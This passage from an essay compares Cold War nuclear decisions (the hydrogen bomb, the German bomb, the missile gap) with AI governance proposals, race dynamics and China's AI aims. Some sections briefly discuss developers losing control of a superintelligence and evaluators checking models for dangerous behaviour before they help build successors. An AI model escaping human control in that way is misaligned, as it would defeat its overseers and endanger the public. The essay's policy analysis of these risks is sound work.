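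Senator McMahon wrote Truman the longest rebuttal, and accused the advisers of contradicting themselves. He asked why they singled out the Super for objection if it could do no more than existing bombs, and how existing bombs could counter it if it was an entirely new kind of weapon. By his figures, about 23 fission bombs would match a Super that destroyed 150 square miles. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and pointed to the deaths from conventional bombing in Hamburg and Tokyo.

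The advisers could have used McMahon's own figures to reply to him. He estimated that one fission bomb would destroy about 6.5 square miles, and he put the areas of Moscow and Leningrad at 120 and 110 square miles, so about 35 bombs would have covered both cities. The United States had roughly 170 by the end of 1949, according to figures the government later declassified. Some bombers would have failed to get through, but the threat was already severe, and a larger bomb would not have destroyed Moscow any more completely.

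The two sides also disagreed about what the arsenal had to be able to do. The advisers wanted to know if it was enough to deter an attack or retaliate after one, while McMahon wanted enough to win a war. He thought that using hydrogen bombs early against cities and industry would free hundreds of fission bombs for use against enemy air bases.

### Truman's decision

On 19 November Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. The three met as a group only twice. Johnson bypassed the other two and sent the Joint Chiefs' paper to Truman, according to Oxford University Press. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint.

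Truman had largely made up his mind by 19 January 1950. When his three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January, the meeting lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed it in The New York Review of Books in 1982. According to an account that probably came from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice."

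That day Truman told the public only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Secrecy had kept the debate very small. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised on the decision without knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. The advisers, the commissioners and McMahon all wanted the president to explain the issue to the public, though they disagreed about what he should say. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it secret. When newspapers began to cover the subject in January, Truman pressed for a decision before public discussion spread.

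Bundy thought that Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him, but that the choice was too narrow. In Bundy's view, the United States could have proposed a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests, and nobody presented this option to the president. Truman did have the elements of such a ban in his files, although no official had turned them into a proposal and argued for it. The Commission told him in its memorandum that Fermi and Rabi would renounce the weapon only if the Soviet Union did the same, and that the United States believed it could detect a first Soviet test. McMahon, in his letter, attacked the idea of relying on a "mere paper pledge".

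On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote that exploring the Super was unavoidable, yet within ten days he signed the majority annex to the General Advisory Committee's report, which opposed developing it. Bundy, who became his friend, suspected that disgust at the lobbying by Strauss, Teller and Lawrence had pushed him into a position that was "logically weak and politically unappealing". Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms-control plan looser than the official American one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

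### A halt that needed no inspectors

A test ban would not have required any foreigner to enter Soviet territory, so it would have avoided one of the main obstacles to the Baruch Plan. American aircraft had detected the Soviet test of August 1949 by collecting radioactive debris over the Pacific, and a successful hydrogen bomb test would have been easier to detect because the explosion would be far more powerful. The ban could have allowed laboratory research to continue, because neither country could rely on a design it had never tested.

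The proposal to outlaw the hydrogen bomb had to come before the first test, because afterward at least one side would know that the weapon worked. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, Fermi recalled thinking that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, transcript edited by Polenberg, 2002).

Vannevar Bush revived the idea in 1952 as a member of the disarmament panel that Oppenheimer chaired. According to the State Department minutes for 6 May, he suggested that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union made the same promise. He saw this partly as an experiment to learn whether the Soviet government would keep its word. The two countries would not have to negotiate a system of inspection first. At the same meeting Allen Dulles suggested another limited test, in which each country would open a single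 factory or military installation to a neutral UN commission. Unlike Bush's proposal, this required Soviet consent to at least one visit.

Bush took his idea to Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme with so much technical and political momentum. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test to seek an agreement. The United States went ahead with the test on 1 November 1952.

McMahon had raised two practical objections to this kind of pledge in 1949. He had heard that distant instruments would not detect the fusion fuel after an explosion, and he saw little benefit in learning about a Soviet test if the United States was already too far behind. Detection turned out to be manageable. York writes that Americans would have known immediately that the Soviet explosion of August 1953 was partly thermonuclear. He also answers the worry about falling behind by noting that it usually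 took several years to go from a successful prototype to a large number of weapons.

Defining a violation would have been harder than Bundy implied. A boosted fission bomb also burns fusion fuel, and the advisers wanted to test one in 1951. A ban on every explosion involving fusion would have stopped that work. A limit on explosive power, for example one megaton, would have allowed boosting and prohibited the first American hydrogen device, but it would also have allowed the smaller thermonuclear design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

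### The scorpions essay and the security hearing

By 1952 Oppenheimer had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb programme itself. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a much more promising design in 1951, and Oppenheimer later testified that its technical appeal had ended the argument over whether to try it. He turned his attention to the danger of an arms race that the public knew almost nothing about.

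In February 1953 Oppenheimer gave a talk to the Council on Foreign Relations that drew on the disarmament panel's report, according to johnw's *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*. A version appeared in Foreign Affairs that July as *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. Oppenheimer compared the two powers to a pair of scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other but only by risking its own life. A large lead in numbers would therefore count for less and less. He asked the government to tell Americans more about the nuclear danger, share more information with allies and improve air defence. The essay did not call for a ban on hydrogen bombs.

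Oppenheimer's enemies were gaining influence. Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. In November William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his letter to Truman, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. The government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December, and a three-man board held a hearing in April and May 1954.

Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, used the 1949 report against Oppenheimer. In an exchange reported in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb then read out the majority's sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer had to agree that this meant opposition to the programme itself, not only to a crash effort. Robb also challenged Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been unanimous.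 Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer before the meeting that, with regret, he could not conclude that the United States should hold back.

Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if Oppenheimer had no say in public matters. The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, said that opposition to the hydrogen bomb was irrelevant, but he also wanted advisers to believe sincerely that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy observed that President Eisenhower would have failed this test. The Atomic Energy Commission then upheld the result four to one, citing Oppenheimer's character and associations. Smyth, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, dissented.

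In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, on the grounds that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. The annulment came 55 years after his death and did not settle whether he had been right in 1949 to advise against developing the hydrogen bomb.

### Whether restraint would have worked

York used the dates of the tests to estimate what would have happened if Truman had followed the advisers but Stalin had built the hydrogen bomb anyway. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

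| Date | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952, local time | "Mike", United States | About 10 megatons | First two-stage device; at about 80 tons, far too heavy to be a practical bomb |
| November 1952 | "King", United States | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4", Soviet Union | A few hundred kilotons | Large amount of fissile material igniting a fairly small amount of fusion fuel |
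| 1 March 1954 | "Bravo", United States | 15 megatons | Two-stage design that the Air Force could adapt for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage bomb | A few megatons | True hydrogen bomb, comparable in design to Bravo |

In a two-stage bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate supply of fusion fuel. Engineers can make this second stage as large as they like. They could not enlarge the Soviet device of 1953 in the same way, so the Soviet Union did not have an equivalent of Mike until 1955. York gives the date as 23 November.

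York assumes that without Truman's order the United States would have continued to improve its fission bombs and started a crash programme only after Joe 4. In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union still tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955. An American programme that took as long as the real one would have produced an equivalent of Mike in April 1956, five months later. With faster computers and the results of the booster tests, it might have done so as early as September 1955, two months before the Soviet Union. A difference of a few months would have mattered little, because each country would then have needed years to build a stockpile. In the meantime the United States would have had a large stock of fission bombs, including some as powerful as King.

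York thinks it more likely that the Soviet two-stage bomb would have come later still, in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from the Mike test that a much more powerful design was possible. This is less certain, since they might have found the design anyway. But even the less favourable case contradicts Strauss's belief that waiting would have left the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy.

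Bundy accepted the technical argument but not the political one. He thought any president who had held back would have suffered severe political damage when the Soviet Union appeared to break through in 1953. York's calculation compares arsenals and leaves out how a frightened Congress might have changed the policy.

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of both Soviet bombs, made a stronger case against unilateral restraint in his memoirs. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet atomic project, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them. He believed they would have taken an American halt for a trick, or for weakness or stupidity, and tried to exploit it. Sakharov did not take part in Stalin's decisions, but what he wrote fits the lack of any known Soviet hesitation. His account seriously undermines the majority's hope that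 Moscow might follow an American example.

It is less damaging to the idea of a mutual test ban. Stalin could have agreed to one while continuing research, but he would then have had to choose between openly breaking it and leaving his designs untested. He died in March 1953, five months before Joe 4, and York thought a delay might have left the matter to Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms. York put the chance of stopping the superbomb well below even, but thought the benefit worth a small risk. Bundy complained that Washington never asked Stalin for a ban, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

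The strongest case for a missed chance is that the United States could have postponed the Mike test for a few months in 1952 to find out whether Moscow was interested in an agreement. The delay would have carried little risk, because Mike was not yet a usable weapon and the King fission bomb could provide very large explosions in the meantime.

### Proposals to stop before superintelligence

Several proposals from 2026 would stop AI development before anyone builds the most dangerous version, as Fermi and Rabi hoped to do with the Super. Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* makes a similar point about national security, that a government could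 lose control of military systems that depend on AI.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, says that developing superintelligence would mean handing control of the weapon to the weapon itself. A country in that position would gain nothing by winning the race. If governments believed this argument, a superintelligence ban would be easier to agree on than a hydrogen bomb ban was. Nobody in 1949 thought that the Soviet Union would lose control of a hydrogen bomb to the bomb itself, and Stalin had strong reasons to want one.

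However, governments may not believe that developers could lose control of a superintelligence. If leaders in Washington or Beijing expect to control one, the Joint Chiefs' 1949 argument that the rival must not be the only side with the hydrogen bomb applies almost unchanged. The National Institute for Public Policy's view that American and Chinese aims are fundamentally opposed would then count against a treaty. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how much evidence there is that developers could lose control, and on whether both governments find it convincing.

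In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warned in the title of a November reply that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". This is a serious problem for any list of warning signs, because a list broad enough to catch superintelligence early may also catch useful systems that people already have.

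Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. It would interfere less with ordinary uses of AI and would target the process that might make later steps too fast for governments to control.

Dario Amodei prefers slowing AI development to prohibiting it, and he opposes a general pause. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation to carry this out. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. After producing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

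The proposed wait is more like postponing the Mike test than like the majority's call never to build the Super. It would give evaluators time to look for dangerous behaviour before the model influenced its successor. But American legislation would bind only companies under American jurisdiction, so the wait would be unilateral unless other countries adopted it too.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of waiting could grow. Suppose that using the new model would make research *s* times as fast, and that the company continues at its old speed during a wait of *w* days. It then completes work that would have taken only *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses

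*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set research back by 45 days. If it would make research ten times as fast, the wait would set research back by 81 days. A company with a six-month lead over a rival that did not wait would still be ahead after either delay, but repeated waits might use up its lead. The wait would therefore set research back most when a new model was most useful for AI research, which is also when the case for checking it would be strongest.

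### Whether AI has a comparable test

A thermonuclear test had three features that made a halt attractive. It was hard to carry out by accident, other countries could detect it from far away, and it came before anyone had a large number of weapons. Progress in AI lacks all three to some degree.

Recursive self-improvement has no obvious starting point. Models already write software for AI companies and help run experiments, while people still choose many of the questions and check the results. If a law set the limit at a certain share of research work done by models, or at the point where a model completes a whole project unaided, companies could divide work between people and machines to stay just under it. Even the line between boosted bombs and hydrogen bombs was easier to draw, because inspectors or distant instruments could in principle measure an explosion's power.

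Superintelligence may be hard to recognise in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI training, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the critical thresholds "may not be obvious" and that a laboratory might cross one without realising. By contrast, a country could not have exploded a ten-megaton bomb unknowingly, because doing so required special fuel, a workable design and a remote test site.

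AI training also produces no debris that other countries could detect. Satellites may reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders learn about a model when its developer releases it or someone leaks the information, and by then the company may have used it internally for months. Monitoring the chips could help outsiders learn sooner, but it would require the sort of access that Bush's proposal avoided.

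After the Mike test, the United States still had to develop a bomb that an aircraft could carry, but a trained model needs no such conversion. A rule that applied only once tests had shown a model to be superintelligent would therefore come too late. Legislators would have to stop development earlier, using the size of a training run or the abilities of the previous model as a warning, and accept that they would sometimes stop the development of a harmless model.

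Amodei's wait comes closest to a usable line, because a company knows when it has finished training a model and when it first assigns that model to research. Regulators would still have to define "much stronger", and evaluators inside the company would have to watch what staff did with the model. The United States could require this of its own companies. Extending it to China would require each government to have enough access to the other's laboratories to know that the wait had begun and that nobody was using the new model during it.

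## Racing a misjudged rival: the German bomb and the missile gap

The officials who wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were roughly right about what Soviet scientists could do, but on two other occasions American officials badly misjudged a rival. They started the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, though Germany was far behind. From 1957 to 1961, many of them believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles, though it was also far behind.

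### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and in April 1939 the German government started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and might have started earlier.

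That year the United States began to build factories. Germany kept its project small and worked mainly on reactors, because its officials judged that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody was likely to finish one during the war.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence officers had concluded that the German project was not serious, because they could track Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, too easily and saw no sign of large plants. General Groves replied in January 1944 that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not treat the question as closed while contrary reports remained unexplained. But by June, Henry Stimson was telling members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense.

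The Alsos Mission, a unit of scientists and soldiers that the US Army created in 1943, went to Europe to find out. Its teams followed the front, and sometimes moved ahead of it, to seize laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 they searched Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later wrote that they found "irrefutable documentary evidence" there that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. He was less certain at the time, and he and Groves waited for confirmation from the scientists and materials the Allies captured in the spring of 1945.

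The American project did not slow down. After two years of construction, Oak Ridge and Hanford were only starting to produce material in quantity. Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb against Japan. Groves testified at Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the project.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had dropped out of the race. *Rotblat Account* recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for most of the year because the Germans might still have found a shortcut, as he explained in a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers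 had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved the accusation, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

His colleagues therefore had no chance to debate his reason for leaving. From other conversations, Rotblat gathered that most of those who shared his concerns stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

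People who favour racing draw the opposite lesson. The American government could not have known in 1942 that Germany was behind, and a German monopoly on the bomb might have lost the war. Even a small chance of that outcome justified spending $2 billion. This is a convincing argument for starting the project and continuing it through most of 1944, because failing to find a secret programme does not prove there is none. But it does not explain why the work went on at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the government had other reasons for continuing, and the few people allowed to discuss those reasons spent little time asking whether they were good enough.

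### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The following month, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it made a crash effort. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

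The figure of 500 came from an earlier mistake, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter of a CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, edited by Bird and Bird. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 heavy bombers flying past. The Air Force inferred a high rate of production, and the agencies forecast 500 bombers within a few years, about the number American planners thought the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States. CIA economists then studied photographs of the aircraft. The tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between, so the factory was probably making bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept their belief about what the Soviet Union wanted, and according to Kaplan the Air Force moved the number 500 from bombers to missiles.

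The agencies lowered their forecast in February 1960, but it was still far too high. The table compares the lowered forecast with the revised estimate of September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, and with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
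|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

There had been signs of the mistake. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August it had counted only 15. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they found no trace of such an effort.

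The Air Force answered that U-2 spy planes had not yet covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, said in briefings that the missing missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, failing to find missiles could not count as evidence against the forecast.

The U-2 flights ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. Three months later the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where launch sites were most likely. They concluded that the first Soviet ICBM had been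 too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a smaller one. The Air Force still dissented and put the number of launchers at about 50.

### Who gained from the missile gap, and what the United States built

The Air Force stood to gain money from its own high estimate of Soviet missiles, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one. So did Convair, which made the Atlas missile. One of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, and Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the charge to Eisenhower. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Khrushchev also benefited for a time, because the mistaken belief that he had a large missile force made his threats over Berlin more credible.

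This doesn't prove that the Air Force lied. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defense secretary in January 1961, said in a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that he thought it had misread the data in good faith. The Army and Navy gave the lowest estimates and came closest to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money. The Navy's record was also poor, since its head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

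Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the Soviet bombers that had been predicted but never appeared. He could not explain his doubts to the public without revealing the U-2 spy flights, so his critics thought he was complacent.

In the panic after Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. McNamara discovered within three or four weeks of taking office that the missile gap was in America's favour. He recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

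The build-up continued anyway. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara justified his recommended forces by the need to strike back at Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations after an attack, a need that did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers in submarines (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*). In the same speech, he acknowledged that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans, and that its build-up was bound to affect what the Soviet Union did next.

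The false estimates were only part of the cause. Eisenhower's government had started both missile programs, and McNamara thought it was right to. The missiles were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on open airfields, which made them worth having even against a small Soviet force. The error mostly affected how quickly the United States built them and how many it thought it needed.

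Total stockpiles show how lopsided the race was. The American figures below are rounded from declassified government numbers. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, whose work is also the main source for charts by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1953 | 1,200 | 120 |
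| 1957 | 5,500 | 660 |
| 1961 | 22,200 | 2,500 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

Sources differ on the size of the stockpiles. The Carnegie Endowment gives 200 American weapons for 1949, and older estimates put the Soviet peak at about 45,000, which explains world totals of almost 70,000. But throughout the missile gap years the United States had between eight and twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and its stockpile quadrupled. Much of that growth came from plants that Truman had ordered in the early 1950s, so fear of a gap cannot have caused most of it.

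### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. According to War on the Rocks, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

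President Trump has made the same comparison. In the November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, he described a race for global technological dominance and a task comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams (2026). The commission wanted a programme to build AGI, but the mission only directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "Whoever wins AI wins."

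Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to determine which countries held military power, and he thought the US government would have to take charge of building it. He warned that American companies protected their methods and model weights so poorly that China could steal them and erase the American lead. He also argued that a lead of two years, unlike a lead of two months, would let a country spend several months making its AI safe without falling behind.

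### How a close race reduces safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this effect mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

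A team scores 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team scores 0 after a disaster. A team therefore considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1, and half as good as its own when *e* = 0.5.

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, and both know that A is ahead by a margin *d*. B can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s*A − *d*, where *s*A is A's safety. That would give B a score of about *s*A − *d*, while letting A win would give it (1 − *e*)*s*A. B therefore cuts its safety and overtakes whenever

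*s*A − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*A, or *s*A > *d*/*e*.

To stay ahead, A has to reduce its safety to *d*/*e*, unless its lead is large enough for it to keep full safety. If *d* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.5, A settles at 20 percent of full safety and B at 10 percent.

The result is different if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both know only that each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each team then expects to win half the time, so a small increase in safety raises its expected benefit by half that increase. But the increase also makes the team slightly more likely to lose, which lowers its expected benefit by *e* times *s* times the increase. The two effects balance when *s* = 1/(2*e*).

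| What the teams know | Winner's safety if *e* = 1 | Winner's safety if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A is ahead by 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| A is ahead by 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| A is ahead by 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Nothing about either team | 50% | 100% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that more information makes a race more dangerous. In this example, full knowledge reduces the winner's average safety from 50 to 33 percent when *e* is 1, and from 100 to 58 percent when *e* is 0.5. The loss comes from close races. If each team knows only its own capability, the averages are 33 and 44 percent, so also learning the rival's capability improves safety when *e* is 0.5.

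The two nuclear cases suggest a further variation. Suppose A is ahead by 0.5 but believes it is ahead by only 0.1, and *e* is 1. A cuts its safety to 10 percent when it would have won with 50, raising the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 percent for no gain. In the missile gap, such a mistake led the United States to spend money on weapons it did not need. A leading AI developer that made the same mistake might skip safety work.

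The model supports Aschenbrenner's point that a larger lead allows more safety. But halving *e* has the same effect as doubling the lead, so a government that persuades its developers to see a Chinese success as a catastrophe makes the race more dangerous even if the lead stays the same. The model leaves out many features of a real race, including that developers can revise their choices along the way, that several can succeed, and that some safety work also makes a product better.

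Researchers disagree about whether more openness would help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage warns against speed because competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. If the model is right, openness would have helped in 1944 and 1960, when the rival was far behind, but it could do harm when two developers are almost level and each learns how close the other is.

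### Objections to an AI race

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield used the German bomb and the missile gap as warnings for people who work on AI. He compared Leo Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who believed in the missile gap until 1961. Both were intelligent, well connected and worried about catastrophe, and both helped their country race against a rival that was not really competing. Belfield advised people who work on AI to check whether there is a race before joining it or telling a government about it.

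RAND's experience shows how access to secrets can make this harder. Kaplan writes that from 1959 its analysts saw only the Air Force's estimates, not the lower ones from other agencies. They tested their conclusions against assumptions that seemed cautious, 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, but did not know that some agencies were predicting only 50.

Belfield chose his two cases because the fears were false, so they are not a fair sample of the Cold War. The Soviet atomic bomb arrived sooner than most American officials had expected, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb project was real. The history is a stronger argument for checking a rival's progress than for assuming that the rival is behind.

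Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another Cambridge researcher, applied this test to China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, although American companies and officials regularly spoke as if it were. He thought such claims helped companies resist regulation and could bring about the race they described, by convincing Beijing that it had to compete. The missile gap offers some support for this worry. In 1960 the Soviet Union was not racing as Americans imagined, but it greatly expanded its missile force over the following decade, after the American build-up and its own retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

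Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept much more of the racers' view. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race would then defeat itself in three ways:

- A rival that expected to lose would have good reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finished.
- The leader would have less time to learn how to control its AI, and might lose control of it.
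- Whoever commanded the AI could use it to overturn democracy at home, which the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both be better off holding back, provided each trusted the other to do the same. The first point depends least on disputed facts about AI, since the rival only has to believe that superintelligence would be decisive. The second is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do, because leaders who are confident they can control the technology will ignore the risk of losing control. None of the three points shows that one country should stop while the other carries on, and Aschenbrenner could reply that if America slowed down, China might create the same dangers.

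### How far China trails and what it wants

China is a much closer competitor in AI than Germany was in atomic bombs. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Outsiders can measure this gap because companies release their models, often with downloadable weights in China's case, and anyone can run the same tests on them.

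These comparisons leave out the stronger models that the leading American companies use only internally, so the real gap may be wider. Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips, which limits how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. A developer that learns partly from American models might stay seven months behind for years without being able to overtake them.

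The evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliant AI development strongly oriented towards applications. In August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan would make China a powerful economic competitor, but it is not a crash programme to build superintelligence.

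Some Chinese companies have more ambitious aims. DeepSeek says that it wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the company's long-term goal. The Chinese government could decide to back such an effort, or may already be doing so in secret. A large effort would need a great many chips, so intelligence agencies should look for unexplained purchases, new data centres with no obvious customers, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Soviet physicists realised that the United States was working on a bomb when leading researchers stopped publishing.

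## Inspectors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI

In 1946 Oppenheimer proposed an international body that would own atomic plants. Governments instead built a looser system over the following decades, in which countries run their own reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which is why many plans for an international AI agreement copy this system, usually with advanced chips in place of uranium.

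### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's bargain

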